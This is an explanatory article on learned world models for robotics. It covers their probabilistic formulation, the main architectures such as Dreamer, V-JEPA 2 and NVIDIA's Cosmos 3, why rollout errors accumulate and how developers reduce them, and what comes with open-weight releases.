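# Open-weight world models for simulation and robotics: what they are and how their quality is evaluated

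## What is a world model, and how does it differ from a language model?

A world model is a program, learned from data, that predicts how an environment will change, usually in response to an action. Robot developers use one to predict the result of a movement without having the robot make it. A language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, predicts how a text continues. The two share much of their underlying technology, and some recent systems do both jobs, which is partly why people disagree about the term "world model".

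A robot arm is about to push aside a cup that stands four centimetres from the edge of a table, to reach something behind it. The *state* is the full situation at this instant, including where the cup is, how heavy it is, how much water it holds, and how slippery the table is. The robot has only *observations*, such as a camera image and readings from the sensors in its joints. An *action* is a command to the arm, such as moving the gripper two centimetres to the left, and the *policy* is the program, now usually a neural network, that chooses actions from observations. A world model can take the camera image and a command and predict the next image, then take its own predicted image and another command, and so on for twenty commands. This chain of predictions is a *rollout*, and if its last frame shows the cup on the floor, the robot should push differently.

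### The formal contrast

Most of the field describes this loop as a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) writes it as two probability distributions, p(next state | state, action) for the next state and p(observation | state) for each observation. "Partially observable" means that an observation may not reveal the full state. For example, an opaque cup gives the same camera image whether it is full or empty.

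Since one image leaves so much out, a world model works from the history, meaning every observation and action so far. In Zhu's definition it learns an approximation to

p(oₜ₊₁ | hₜ, aₜ)

which is the probability of the next observation o, given the history h and the current action a. (Some models predict a latent state, a compact internal description of the scene, instead of an image.) The rules of probability break this quantity into three factors, given here without Zhu's extra variable for which kitchen or factory the robot is in:

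p(oₜ₊₁ | hₜ, aₜ) = ∫ p(oₜ₊₁ | sₜ₊₁) · p(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ) · p(sₜ | hₜ, aₜ) dsₜ dsₜ₊₁

Read from right to left, the expression has three steps: estimate which states are likely, move each one forward under the action, and predict what the camera would show. If the arm brushed the cup a moment ago and the cup barely moved, the cup is more likely to be full, and the predicted result of the next push should change too. In a typical world model, the network has to learn to produce the same answer by fitting data, because nobody programs these steps into it.

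A language model learns a distribution with a simpler formula, p(next token | earlier tokens), where tokens are words or pieces of words. Multiplying these probabilities for every token in a text gives the probability of the whole text. The formula does not distinguish actions from their results.

### Why an action is not more text to continue

Some developers write robot commands as tokens, mix them with the observations and train a next-token predictor on the combined sequence. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) illustrates a problem with this approach using a toy example. One of two boxes holds a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the box with the prize. A sequence model then learns from records of which box the expert opened and what was inside, but the records omit what the expert knew. In those records, whichever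 box the expert opens contains the prize, so the model's probability of a prize given either box is 1.

When the model picks the box itself, it picks at random, because each box is chosen in half the records. It then predicts a prize with certainty, although the correct probability is one half. The mistake is to count the model's own random pick as evidence about where the prize is. Ortega and colleagues instead treat the pick as an intervention, written do(a), which cuts the link between the hidden location and the choice: p(prize | do(box 1)) = ½ · 1 + ½ · 0 = ½. They point out that control engineers habitually avoid this mistake by treating an action as an index that selects one distribution from a family, never as a random event from which to draw conclusions.

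The training data can cause a separate problem. Suppose a person demonstrates pushing cups and pushes hard only when a cup stands on a thin rubber mat, which the person can see but the camera doesn't capture. In the recorded data, hard pushes never topple a cup. This could be because hard pushes are harmless or because the mat kept the cups upright, and the data fit both explanations equally well. In the formula above, the error enters through p(sₜ | hₜ, aₜ), because the action gives information about the state in the demonstrations but gives none when a robot chooses its own action.

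The proof in *On the Capability Separation Between World-Model Policy Learning and Imitated World-Action Models* (2026) constructs two environments that produce identical demonstration data but respond differently when someone else chooses the action, so more data of the same kind could not tell them apart. A simpler case of the same problem is an action that never occurs in the data. *WhatIf* (2026) shows that predicting from recorded actions gives the same answer as predicting the effect of a chosen action if the records cover that action and nothing unrecorded influenced both the demonstrator's choice and the outcome (along with two more technical assumptions). Under these conditions, hidden state can make a prediction uncertain but does not by itself bias it. For example, a cup's unknown weight causes no bias if the demonstrator didn't know it either.

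Even a model trained on clean data can make predictions that depend little on the action it is given. *AnyGoal* (Nam, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) explains how this happens in Push-T, a standard task in which an agent pushes a block to a target. When the expert is far from the block, it nearly always moves towards it, so a model can fit the data by learning what usually happens next, without using the action. Models trained on Push-T did badly on a variant in which the agent must avoid the block, although the training data covered each position and each movement separately. The extreme case is a video generator that receives no actions, which Zhu notes averages over whatever the people in its training videos tended to do.

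### Differences that matter in practice

Text is plentiful and already contains everything a language model has to predict. Video is plentiful too, but it seldom comes with a record of the forces or commands that produced the motion, and recordings that include them mostly come from instrumented robots. Dubois (2026), in *From Tokens to States*, calls the drop in the amount of data between video alone and video with recorded actions a cliff. Developers usually work around it by training a model on a lot of video first and adding actions later. Meta's V-JEPA 2 learned from over a million hours of internet video and then from 62 hours of robot data, according to Wang, Deng and colleagues (2026) in *From Generation to Simulation*.

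The outputs also differ. A language model picks from a fixed list of tokens, while a world model for robotics has to produce many continuous quantities, such as positions, angles and brightness. Zhu contrasts a typical arm command of seven numbers with an image of hundreds of thousands or millions of pixel values. A world model's steps also have a duration. No particular time passes between one token and the next, but a predicted frame belongs to a definite moment, so a prediction in which the cup reaches the edge half a second late is wrong even if every frame looks right.

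Developers can check a world model's prediction about a pushed cup by pushing the cup, filming what happens, and comparing the two. A language model's training score measures how well it predicts text, and *Why We Need World Models for AGI* (2026) stresses that a high score does not guarantee that the events described are causally consistent. The difference is one of degree, since anyone can run a program that a language model has written or check its proof. But for a world model of a table and a cup, robot developers can measure the outcome of practically every prediction if they are willing to devote robot time to it.

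### Where the line blurs

Dubois argues that language models are already world models of a degenerate kind, in which the state is the text so far and the only action is to append a token. The mapping is valid, but it makes the environment trivial, because appending a token to a text always yields the text plus that token. The language model has learned which token to append, which is closer to a policy than to a prediction of consequences.

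A better reason to doubt a sharp line between world models and language models is that the next-token method also works on images. *Beyond Visual Fidelity* (2026) builds world models that take in frames and actions as one sequence and generate the next frame patch by patch, much as a language model writes a sentence. One version generates continuous values, and another picks each patch from a fixed vocabulary, so discrete output is not unique to language models.

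Language models can also simulate environments that consist of text. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) surveys such "text world models", including ones that predict the web page, terminal output or software response an agent's action would produce. In *From Word to World*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured how accurately language models predict the next state of an environment. In ALFWorld, a household game played in text, the best of seven commercial models of that year predicted it exactly 77% of the time after seeing three examples. A small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, reached 99.9% after fine-tuning on recorded transitions. In WebShop, a simulated online shop with far more varied responses, the best commercial model reached 66% and the fine-tuned Qwen model 79%.

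Li and colleagues then let agents act inside the fine-tuned model and replayed the same actions in the real environment. In ALFWorld, the replayed actions succeeded 96% as often as agents that worked in the real environment from the start, but in WebShop only 67% as often. So a language model can become a decent world model of a small, rule-bound text environment, but this one needed training on transitions. The survey *World Models* (2026) also reports that the accuracy of language-based world models drops substantially as rollouts get longer.

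The usual evidence that language models can represent a world internally is Othello-GPT, a network trained only on move sequences from the board game Othello. Researchers found that it had an internal representation of the game's state. Zhu accepts this as evidence that next-token prediction can produce representations of a world, but adds that it does not guarantee reliable predictions about unfamiliar actions or long stretches of time. That assessment seems right, because Othello has only 64 squares and exact rules, and the recorded moves fully determine the position, whereas no transcript determines a physical property such as the friction under a cup.

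Finally, some models handle text, video and action together. If a training sequence is ordered as task, observation, action, observation, a model trained to predict the next item learns a policy when it predicts the action and a world model when it predicts the observation that follows. If the future observation comes before the action, the model instead learns to infer which action links the two observations. NVIDIA's Cosmos 3 uses one shared backbone with separate modes for generating video with sound, predicting the result of given actions, and producing actions along with their expected visual results. For such a system, it makes more sense to ask which mode is in use than whether the whole system is a world model.

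### From Craik to neural networks

The idea of a world model predates modern computers. In *The Nature of Explanation*, Craik (1943) proposed that thought works by imitating external processes. An organism that carries a "small-scale model" of reality "and of its own possible actions" can try out alternatives and react to situations before they arise. Craik compared this to Kelvin's tide predictor, a machine of pulleys and levers that looks nothing like the sea but gives the height of the tide. A model's parts must relate to one another in the same way as those of the thing it imitates, but the model doesn't have to look like it. The same point comes up in the current debate over whether world models should predict pixels.

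Sutton (1990), in *Integrated Modeling and Control Based on Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Programming*, turned this into an algorithm called Dyna. The program alternates between acting in the world by trial and error and planning with a learned model of the world, which it updates from what happened. In a navigation task, it used the model to plan better routes. In a follow-up paper, *Dyna, an Integrated Architecture for Learning, Planning, and Reacting*, Sutton described the learned models as "ofttimes incorrect".

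In 2018, Ha and Schmidhuber applied the approach to image observations using deep networks. According to Wang and colleagues, one network compressed each image into a short list of numbers, another predicted how those numbers would change, and a small linear controller learned to act inside the predicted environment. Much of the later work builds on this design.

### The dispute over the term

The term "world model" now covers very different systems. *Agentic World Modeling* (Chu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) observes that a vision researcher may judge a world model by how good its frames look, and a reinforcement-learning researcher by whether it helps an agent do better at its task, so two papers can both report strong progress and have no result in common.

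Fei-Fei Li, the computer scientist behind the company World Labs, proposed the most influential recent classification of world models in World Labs' *Renderers, Simulators, Planners, and the Loop That Connects Them* (2026). It sorts systems by output. Renderers produce pixels for people to look at, simulators produce state (geometry and motion that a program can compute with), and planners produce actions. A renderer can show a city that looks flawless from the air but whose buildings fall apart when someone drives between them, which makes it no good for training a robot. Li ranks simulators as the most consequential of the three. She has a commercial interest in that ranking, because World Labs sells Marble, a product that generates explorable 3D scenes with collision geometry, and she presents it as the company's first move into simulation. The classification is still useful, including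 for policy. In Stanford HAI's *Why Governing World Models Is AI's Next Big Policy Challenge*, Li says that the categories call for very different governance.

Yann LeCun argues that reconstructing pixels wastes capacity on details such as lighting and texture, and that a model should instead predict in latent space, where it can drop them. Latent prediction can also be faster. Wang and colleagues cite about 16 seconds per action for planning with V-JEPA 2's latent predictions, against about four minutes for a comparable method that generates pixels. However, nobody can look at a latent prediction and see what is missing. In an extreme case described by Zhu, an encoder maps every scene to the same constant, so the model predicts perfectly but its predictions are useless.

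Shanghai AI Laboratory's *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) objects to both positions. It argues that Li's categories classify what someone reads out of a model without defining the model itself. Against LeCun, it argues that reconstruction, though not the final goal, is a good way to find out which information a representation has lost. It defines a world model as a compression of the physical world's state transitions under finite computing resources. This definition is hard to dispute but also hard to use, because any learned predictor compresses its data and the definition does not mention actions, which a robot needs to compare one push with another. A later passage is more practical, reserving the term for systems that keep an internal representation of state, model how it changes over time (and under intervention, where that matters), and make testable predictions.

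That narrower sense is the right one for robotics. Chu and colleagues add three conditions that a model must meet before anyone bases decisions on its rollouts, and a model can meet one while failing the others. The rollouts must stay coherent over many steps, change in the right direction when the action changes, and respect the laws of the domain.

### Physics simulators, digital twins and VLAs

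A physics simulator, such as MuJoCo or NVIDIA's Isaac Sim, also predicts what happens when a robot pushes a cup. Engineers write its equations of motion and contact by hand and describe the scene, including the cup's shape and mass and the friction of the table. A world model learns regularities from recordings instead, so nobody has to build the scene, and the results can look very real. Wang and colleagues mention a test with the video game DOOM in which people could tell real images from generated ones only 58–60% of the time, where guessing gives 50%.

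A world model gives the user less access to physical state than a simulator does, and fewer guarantees about behaviour. A simulator can report the cup's velocity or the contact force at any step, and can give the same result every time for the same push from the same start. A world model mostly returns images. Of the 163 model papers that Wang and colleagues audited, 6 offered a way to query the state of objects or their physical parameters while the model runs, and 45 explicitly reported sensor outputs beyond ordinary colour images. A world model also has no solver to keep the gripper from passing through the cup, and makes this unlikely only to the extent that its training data did.

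The simulator can still be wrong about a particular table. If its friction value is wrong, it gives the same wrong answer every time. Engineers call this mismatch with reality the sim-to-real gap. Zhu, who is not opposed to learned models, calls simulation highly effective for certain tasks and says the difficulty lies in scenes with varied objects, contact and people. Vincent Sitzmann of MIT says of hand-written simulators that "realistically, it just doesn't work", which overstates the problem (MIT CSAIL, *The Revolutionary Implications of World Models*).

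A digital twin is a virtual copy of one particular thing, such as a factory or a robot's work cell, that its owners keep updated to match the original. The term describes the copy's purpose, and its predictions can come from either a physics simulator or a world model.

A vision-language-action model, or VLA, is a policy that takes images and an instruction ("move the cup away from the edge") and outputs motor commands. Developers usually train it to copy demonstrations, and it does not explicitly predict where the cup will end up. General-purpose language models can fill the same role, and Zhu points to recent studies that use GPT-6 Astra and Claude for robot control. A world-action model, or WAM, predicts future observations and actions together, which makes it both a policy and a world model. One such system, Fast-WAM, learns to predict future frames during training but can skip them when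 it runs on the robot, and it performs about as well as systems that generate both frames and actions.

### What robot developers use them for

Zhu and the survey *Toward Unified Robot Learning* (2026) describe several uses for world models. In data generation, a world model produces artificial recordings of robots at work, which developers add to real recordings to train a policy. In policy testing, the policy acts inside the world model, and developers use the rollouts to estimate how it would perform on a real robot. In planning, the robot uses the world model to roll out several candidate action sequences, executes the start of the best one, then observes its surroundings and plans again. In policy training, the policy practises inside the world model by reinforcement learning, and a separate program scores the results. In direct control, a world-action model outputs the robot's commands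 directly.

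## How does a world model turn an action into a predicted future?

All current world models produce rollouts by feeding each prediction back in as input for the next. They differ in what they predict (a short list of numbers, a grid of abstract features or a video) and in what that prediction is compared with during training. Four designs are common in robotics: latent state-space models, joint-embedding predictors, video generators with action inputs, and world-action models.

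### Latent state-space models

The best-known family of this kind is Dreamer, which Hafner and colleagues introduced in 2020. Its state has two parts, a memory vector h and a random part z that stands for whatever the memory leaves open. At each time step the model does the following:

1. It updates the memory from the previous state and action: hₜ = f(hₜ₋₁, zₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁).
2. It estimates z from the memory alone, as a distribution p(zₜ | hₜ).
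3. If a camera image xₜ is available, it computes a better estimate, q(zₜ | hₜ, xₜ).

To predict the result of a push that has not happened yet, the model skips step 3, draws z from the estimate in step 2, and repeats with the next action. No image is necessary along the way. In simplified form, the training loss is

L = −ln p(xₜ | hₜ, zₜ) − ln p(rₜ | hₜ, zₜ) + β · KL[ q(zₜ | hₜ, xₜ) ‖ p(zₜ | hₜ) ]

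The first term is small if a decoder can rebuild the camera image from the state, and the second is small if the state predicts the reward r, a number that measures progress on the task. The KL term measures how far the estimate made without the image was from the estimate made with it. The model learns dynamics by reducing this term. For example, the term is large if the cup has fallen but the estimate made without the image shows it standing.

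Such an explicit state can hold quantities that no single image shows, such as velocity or the presence of an object hidden behind the gripper, and each further prediction step takes the same amount of computation (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026, *A Mechanistic View on Video Generation as World Models*). But the state has a fixed size, so information from the distant past gradually disappears, as the survey *World Models* notes.

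### Joint-embedding prediction

A joint-embedding predictor also works with latent vectors, but it has no decoder, so nothing forces the vectors to hold enough detail to redraw the image. V-JEPA 2, which Assran and colleagues at Meta published in 2025, learns in two stages. In the video stage, the training program hides large parts of a clip. An encoder E turns the visible part into feature vectors, and a predictor P fills in the vectors for the hidden part. The targets come from a second copy of the encoder, Ē, which processes the whole clip:

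L = ‖ P(E(visible part)) − Ē(whole clip) ‖₁, measured on the hidden parts

The weights of Ē are a slow-moving average of E's weights, and training never adjusts them directly to reduce the loss. This is meant to keep the encoder from giving every scene the same vector.

In the robot stage, the researchers freeze the encoder and train a new predictor. It takes the features of the frames so far, the arm's pose and an action, and predicts the features of the next frame. One loss term measures the error in predictions made from real features. Another measures the error at a later frame when the predictor's own output is fed back in. To plan, the robot encodes a photograph of the goal, tries many action sequences in the predictor, and picks the one whose final predicted features are closest to the goal's.

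LeJEPA, which Balestriero and LeCun proposed later in 2025, drops the slow-moving copy of the encoder. It adds a penalty that pushes the feature vectors towards a bell-shaped distribution spread evenly in all directions, which prevents the encoder from producing the same output for every input. LeWorldModel (2026) uses the same penalty to train an encoder and an action-conditioned predictor together.

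### Video models that start from noise

A video generator produces a whole clip at once by gradually removing noise. Most current ones use a method called flow matching, and NVIDIA's technical report *Cosmos 3* (2026) gives a typical version. Take a clean training example x₀ (a compressed video clip) and random noise ε, and mix them in proportion to a noise level σ between 0 and 1:

x_σ = σ·ε + (1 − σ)·x₀

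As σ rises from 0 to 1, x_σ moves in a straight line from data to noise, with constant velocity ε − x₀. The network v_θ receives the mixture, the noise level and the conditions c (such as the first frame, an instruction and the robot's actions), and learns to output that velocity:

L = E ‖ v_θ(x_σ, σ, c) − (ε − x₀) ‖²

Suppose one number in the clip has the clean value 2, the noise is −1 and σ is 0.75. The mixture is 0.75·(−1) + 0.25·2 = −0.25, and the velocity is −1 − 2 = −3. Moving back along the line from σ = 0.75 to 0 gives −0.25 − 0.75·(−3) = 2, which is the clean value.

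During generation the clean value is unknown, so the network outputs an average over all the clips that fit its input. At σ = 1 the input is pure noise, so jumping straight to σ = 0 would produce a blurred average of every future the conditions allow. The program therefore takes small steps, and after each one, fewer futures fit the partly cleaned clip. Different starting noise can lead to a different future.

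### Giving a video generator robot actions

A general video generator accepts text and images but no motor commands. Dianjing, the system in Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), *Most of the Way There*, shows how little a developer may need to add. It starts from MiniMax H3, a generator with 33 billion parameters, and keeps all of them frozen. Each transformer block in H3 already has a set of numbers m(σ) that shift, scale and gate its signals according to the noise level. Dianjing adds a term for the action at each moment:

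m̃ = m(σ) + W·aₜ

Here aₜ is a list of 30 numbers describing the commanded positions, orientations and gripper openings of two arms, both as changes and as absolute values. The matrix W starts at zero, so training begins with an unchanged generator. The new parts, including small trainable additions to the attention layers, total 114 million parameters, or 0.34% of the model. There are about 65 hours of robot data.

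The developers added one component at a time and used a benchmark called WorldOracle to measure how closely the model's predictions matched videos of real robots carrying out the same actions. The score averages how correct the objects' physical states are, how faithfully the model reproduces the area around the contact, and how well the interaction is spatially aligned.

| Version | Average validation score |
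|---|---|
| H3 without robot training | 24.5 |
| + training on robot video, without actions | 38.7 |
| + action input | 52.7 |
| + more training at high noise levels | 61.2 |
| + end of the previous chunk as a reference | 63.3 |

Training on robot video without actions already gains 14 points, so a good part of the score comes from reproducing the right robot in the right sort of scene. Adding actions gains another 14. High-noise training gains more than 8, which is surprising because it adds no parameters. It helps because a video generator determines layout and motion while the clip is still mostly noise, and fills in surface detail later. Whether the gripper touches the cup depends on layout and motion, so Dianjing puts more than half of the training signal at σ ≥ 0.9. The last gain of 2 points is less certain than the others because the validation set has only 47 episodes.

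Other systems give the generator more geometric information. Some draw the robot's commanded pose into an image for every frame, which requires a calibrated camera. *DreamX-Phi 1.0* (2026) instead reserves some attention heads for each arm and transforms their contents by that arm's pose, so that the model relates two moments in the video by how the arm moved between them. It also supplies a map of where in the image the robot should move. In tests on Dianjing's own generator, drawn trajectories lowered the score by 1.5 points and separate action tokens lowered it by 0.4. These results come from one strong generator, and weaker ones may well need the extra input.

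Latent-action methods use video without recorded actions. An encoder compresses two successive frames into a short code, and a decoder reconstructs the second frame from the first frame and the code. Because the code is too small to hold a whole image, it tends to hold what changed between the frames, such as a hand moving left. A developer can pretrain a world model on ordinary video with these codes in place of actions, then use a smaller set of robot recordings to connect real commands to the model.

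DreamDojo, which uses latent actions, was pretrained on 44,000 hours of video from head-mounted cameras. The weakness of latent actions is that they encode every change in the video, including changes the wearer's hand didn't cause, such as camera shake or a second person walking past. DreamDojo scored 52.2 on one WorldOracle track and Dianjing scored 73.5, but the two use different generators, so the gap does not measure the value of latent actions.

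### World-action models

A world-action model generates the actions as well as the video. In flow matching this takes only a small change. The training program adds noise to both, and the network learns the velocity for both:

L = L_video + λ·L_action

The weight λ compensates for the smaller errors on action numbers, and Cosmos 3 multiplies its action loss by 10. Because one network produces both the action and the video, the predicted video shows the expected result of the action the model has chosen. To compare two pushes of a cup, a developer still has to specify each push and have the model predict its result.

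*Cosmos Policy* (2026) also predicts how good the outcome will be. NVIDIA's post-training guide lists its sequence as current state, action, future state, and value, where the value is the total reward predicted from that future state onward. The current state consists of camera images and joint readings, and the model generates the rest by removing noise. A robot can then generate several candidate actions and compare their values. *Cosmos Policy* reports that the task completion rate was 12.5 percent higher on average with this kind of planning in two difficult real-world tasks.

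LingBot-VA, from *Causal World Modeling for Robot Control* (2026), predicts frames and actions in a shared latent space. As the robot moves, the model replaces its predicted frames with real camera images before errors in the predictions can spread far.

### Cosmos 3 in detail

Cosmos 3, which NVIDIA released with open weights in May 2026, combines a language model and a video generator in one transformer. Its input sequence has two parts. The autoregressive part holds text and, if the task requires them, images encoded for understanding. The diffusion part holds compressed video, sound and actions, some clean and some noisy.

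Each part has its own parameters in every layer, including its own attention projections and feed-forward network. NVIDIA started both sets from the same vision-language model, so the 16-billion-parameter Nano version consists of two networks of about 8 billion each. The two sets meet only in the attention operation, where Q, K and V are the usual queries, keys and values:

O_AR = Attention_causal(Q_AR, K_AR, V_AR)

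O_DM = Attention_full(Q_DM, [K_AR; K_DM], [V_AR; V_DM])

Text tokens can attend only to earlier text tokens, while video and action tokens can attend to all tokens, so the instruction can affect the video but not the reverse. Attention within the video is also bidirectional in time, which means an early frame can depend on a later action. Physical causes come before their effects, and *A Mechanistic View on Video Generation as World Models* counts this kind of attention as a loss of causal structure.

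**Actions as relative poses.** Robots differ in their joints and controllers, so Cosmos 3 describes actions by the movement of cameras and grippers. If Tₜ is the gripper's pose at time t, written as a 4 × 4 matrix of rotation and position, the action is

ΔTₜ = Tₜ₋₁⁻¹ · Tₜ

which is the movement as measured from the gripper's previous position. The model receives it as 3 numbers for translation and 6 for rotation. Three numbers would be enough for a rotation, but any three-number description has sudden jumps somewhere, which makes learning harder. One further number gives the gripper's opening, as an absolute value. A single arm thus needs 10 numbers. The AgiBot humanoid needs 29, which fits a head camera (9), two arms (18) and two grippers (2).

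These actions come from recorded changes in the robot's position, not from the commands sent to it. This avoids the details of each controller, but it means the recorded action can include information about the outcome. If a gripper ran into a heavy box and stopped, the recorded action is a short movement, which already shows that something was in the way. A developer who wants to test a command that the robot has not yet carried out has only the intended movement. Dianjing uses commanded actions for this reason.

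**A matrix for each kind of robot.** Vectors of 10 and 29 numbers cannot enter the network through the same door. Cosmos 3 keeps a separate input matrix for each kind of robot k:

z = W_in⁽ᵏ⁾·x + b_in⁽ᵏ⁾

In Nano, z has 4,096 entries, so AgiBot's input matrix has 4,096 × 29, or about 119,000, weights. A matching output matrix turns generated tokens back into actions. All robots share the rest of the network, so what it learns about cups from one robot can in principle help with another. But only 8.7% of the 61,300 hours of data with actions show robots, mostly AgiBot, while 67% show human hands filmed from the head. NVIDIA kept failed attempts in the robot data so that the model would learn what happens when a movement goes wrong.

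The same network has three modes, depending on which tokens are clean and which start as noise. The loss excludes the clean tokens.

| Mode | Clean input | Generated |
|---|---|---|
| Forward dynamics | first image, actions | video |
| Inverse dynamics | video | actions |
| Policy | first image | actions and video |

In NVIDIA's software, the action_mode setting makes the switch. NVIDIA's specialised policy for DROID, a widely used single-arm setup, does not use the common format. It outputs 32 absolute joint positions at a time, at 15 per second. It takes only 4 denoising steps and does not decode the video latents into images, because the robot does not need the images.

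### A published rollout, step by step

The model card for NVIDIA's *Cosmos 3* (2026) includes a script that predicts 64 frames of an AgiBot robot in a supermarket. It works in four chunks:

1. The script sends Nano one real image, a short text prompt and 16 actions of 29 numbers each.
2. The model starts from noise and removes it in 30 steps. It returns 17 frames, made up of the starting image and 16 generated ones.
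3. The script saves the last generated frame as an image file.
4. It sends that image with the next 16 actions, and continues until it has used all four chunks.

The script drops the starting image of each chunk and joins the remaining 4 × 16 = 64 frames into a video, which lasts 6.4 seconds at the default ten frames per second.

In this script, each chunk passes only a single image and the unchanged text prompt to the next. If a cup is tipping over in frame 16, the next chunk starts from a still image of a tilted cup, with no record of how fast it was falling or in which direction. If the gripper hides the cup in that frame, the model has to generate the cup without seeing it or leave it out. Anything an earlier push may have shown about the cup's weight is also lost. The actions still arrive correctly, so the arm can follow its path even when the objects around it are predicted incorrectly.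 NVIDIA lists drift between actions and states among the model's known faults, especially in long outputs.

### Why errors build up

If each chunk preserves an object's state with probability 0.98 and chunks fail independently, the probability that the state is preserved through four chunks is 0.98⁴ ≈ 0.92. Over fifty chunks, or 80 seconds in the format above, it falls to 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.36. To keep the probability at 0.9 over fifty chunks, each chunk would have to preserve the state about 99.8% of the time.

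Small errors in position can also grow by themselves. Let e be the current error, d the new error that each step adds, and k the factor by which the situation magnifies the old error:

eₙ₊₁ = k·eₙ + d

With d = 1 millimetre and 20 steps, the error ends at about 9 millimetres if k = 0.9, 20 if k = 1, and 57 if k = 1.1. An object sliding into a fitted tray has a k below 1 because the tray corrects its position. A cup pushed off-centre has a k above 1. In the earlier example, the cup is less than 57 millimetres from the edge of the table.

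Training makes the problem worse because developers normally train a model to continue from real frames, whereas in a rollout it continues from its own. Bardhan, Drozdik and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Robot World Models*, describe the effect in Ctrl-World, an open robot world model that uses six past frames to generate the next five from three camera angles. When a slight distortion enters the past frames, the next clip starts from an image unlike anything in training and becomes more distorted. In one of their examples, a bowl turns into a shapeless blob within seconds. They argue that more data of the same kind would not help, because real recordings never contain the model's mistakes.

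The simplest protection is to keep rollouts short and start each one from a real observation, as a robot can when it plans one second ahead and then takes a new observation. The other remedies are mainly for cases where this isn't possible, such as when a developer wants to test a policy on a two-minute task inside the model.

### Longer visual memory

More history lets the model recover what the last frame leaves out, but a larger memory doesn't always give a better prediction. *Remembering What Matters for Long-Horizon Robotic World Models* (2026) compares its memory method, ReCAP, with a model that keeps the full context, over 64-frame rollouts with the same starting images and actions. ReCAP lowered the final perceptual error (LPIPS) from 0.159 to 0.106 on CALVIN, a simulated manipulation dataset, and from 0.233 to 0.204 on RT-1, a dataset of real robots. It did better in every paired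 comparison on both datasets.

Dianjing's experiments suggest the same. Passing on the last three compressed latents of each chunk, without first decoding them into images, raised its scores on long tasks by 4.8 points. Passing on images instead caused spatial errors to accumulate from chunk to chunk. Doubling the length of the generated clip lowered the average score by 2.5 points. Keeping the first frame as a permanent anchor lowered the score on AgiBot's long tasks by 10.5 points, because the model began to copy that frame. Even the best version scores much lower on long tasks than on short ones (56.4 against 73.5 for AgiBot on the official test).

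Another option is to add a separate recurrent memory to the video generator. *World Models* describes StateSpaceDiffuser, which does this and keeps its visual context coherent for about ten times as many steps as the generator alone. The memory is in effect a return to the explicit state used in the Dreamer models.

### Training on the model's own outputs

Self-forcing trains the model on its own mistakes, which it would otherwise not encounter during training. The model generates a stretch of video, continues from that imperfect stretch, and learns to bring the continuation back towards the recording. Wang, Deng and colleagues list several video systems that benefit from versions of this method. *AR Forcing* (2026) applies it to robot navigation and finds the largest improvement in stability at long horizons, where errors accumulate most.

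*RoboWorld* (2026) raises two objections. Generating the history one piece at a time slows training. More fundamentally, the recorded next frame may be the wrong target once the history has changed. If the model has placed the gripper two centimetres to the left of its true position, the recorded action now misses the cup, yet the recording shows the cup moving. Training on that pair teaches the model that a cup can move without contact. The second objection is strong for robotics, where an error of two centimetres can determine whether a push happens, and weaker for scenery the robot never touches.

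### Reinforcement learning on rollouts

Bardhan and colleagues also train on generated histories, but they compare several continuations instead of demanding an exact match. Their procedure has four steps:

1. From one real observation, the model generates between 0 and 9 clips, so that the history contains anything from no errors to severe ones.
2. From that same history, it generates 16 alternative continuations.
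3. A program scores each continuation by its visual similarity to the real recording, across all three cameras, and converts the scores into weights r between 0 and 1.
4. An update moves the model towards the better continuations and away from the worse ones.

For the update, let x̂_old be the prediction of a slowly changing reference copy, x̂ the current model's prediction, and x₀ one of the generated continuations. The loss is

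L = r·‖(1 − β)·x̂_old + β·x̂ − x₀‖² + (1 − r)·‖(1 + β)·x̂_old − β·x̂ − x₀‖²

For a single pixel with x̂_old = 0.5, x₀ = 0.7 and β = 1, the loss is smallest at x̂ = 0.7 if the continuation was the best of its group (r = 1). If it was the worst (r = 0), the loss is smallest at x̂ = 0.3, which is equally far from x̂_old in the opposite direction. At r = 0.5, the pixel stays at 0.5.

On the DROID dataset, the method reduced perceptual error on the external cameras by 14% and improved structural similarity on the wrist camera by 9.1%. It beat the strongest earlier model in 98% of paired comparisons, and people preferred it 80% of the time in blind comparisons. These are good results for visual stability, but the reward still measures resemblance to a recording, so *RoboWorld*'s objection partly applies. A continuation where a misplaced cup jumps back to its recorded position could score better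 than one where it correctly stays put.

### Pixels or latent states?

Models that predict pixels differ from models that predict latent states in whether their representations can be turned back into images. The usual labels are a little misleading, because Cosmos 3, a pixel-predicting model, also works on compressed video, reducing each block of 32 × 32 pixels over four frames to one token. Dreamer lies in between, since it needs its decoder for training but not for a rollout.

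A world model must produce images to test a vision-language-action policy, because the policy takes camera images as input. People can also check decoded predictions by eye. A flow model samples its predictions, so a developer can run the same push ten times with different noise and might see the cup fall in three of the runs. V-JEPA 2's predictor instead outputs a single prediction for each action sequence. If the cup could either fall or stay, the training loss favours a compromise between the two, which may match neither outcome.

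The argument for abstract predictions depends on LeCun's point about wasted capacity, which matters most for small objects. A loss over the whole image counts every patch equally, and *DreamX-Phi 1.0* points out that the arm and the object often fill only a small part of the frame. If a cup covers 1% of the patches, a model can leave it out of the prediction with little effect on the average error. DreamX-Phi therefore gives the object's patches extra weight in training. It also uses a frozen V-JEPA model to check that the object's features develop consistently over time, which shows that developers can combine the two approaches.

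Each approach discards something that a robot may need. A video model retains the wood grain of a table but does not explicitly represent weight, friction or force, so it has to infer them again from whatever frames remain in its context. A joint-embedding model can drop the wood grain, but nobody chooses what else it drops, and it could lose a thin film of water on the table because the film looks much like irrelevant shine. Dreamer's reconstruction term favours large areas of the image, as a video loss does, although its reward term can help to keep a small object that matters for the task. Decodable video is currently better for testing policies, because both the policy and the people checking it need images. The case for latent prediction is stronger when a robot must choose its next movement quickly, provided that the features keep what the task depends on.

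## Which world models can be downloaded, and what comes with the weights?

Anyone can download most of the models described so far, but what comes with the weights varies a lot. A company that only wants to generate training videos needs the weights, code to run them and permission to use them. A research group studying why a model moves full and empty cups the same way may also need the training data, which developers withhold more often than any other part.

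### Open weights and open source

A model has *open weights* if its developer has published the trained parameters, so that other people can run it on their own computers and train it further. The term promises nothing else. A release can contain up to six things:

- the weights
- inference code, which loads the weights and produces rollouts
- training code, which adapts the model to a new robot or, in the fullest releases, repeats the original training
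- the training data
- evaluation sets, the recordings on which the developer measured the model's accuracy
- a licence, which sets out what the recipient may do with the rest

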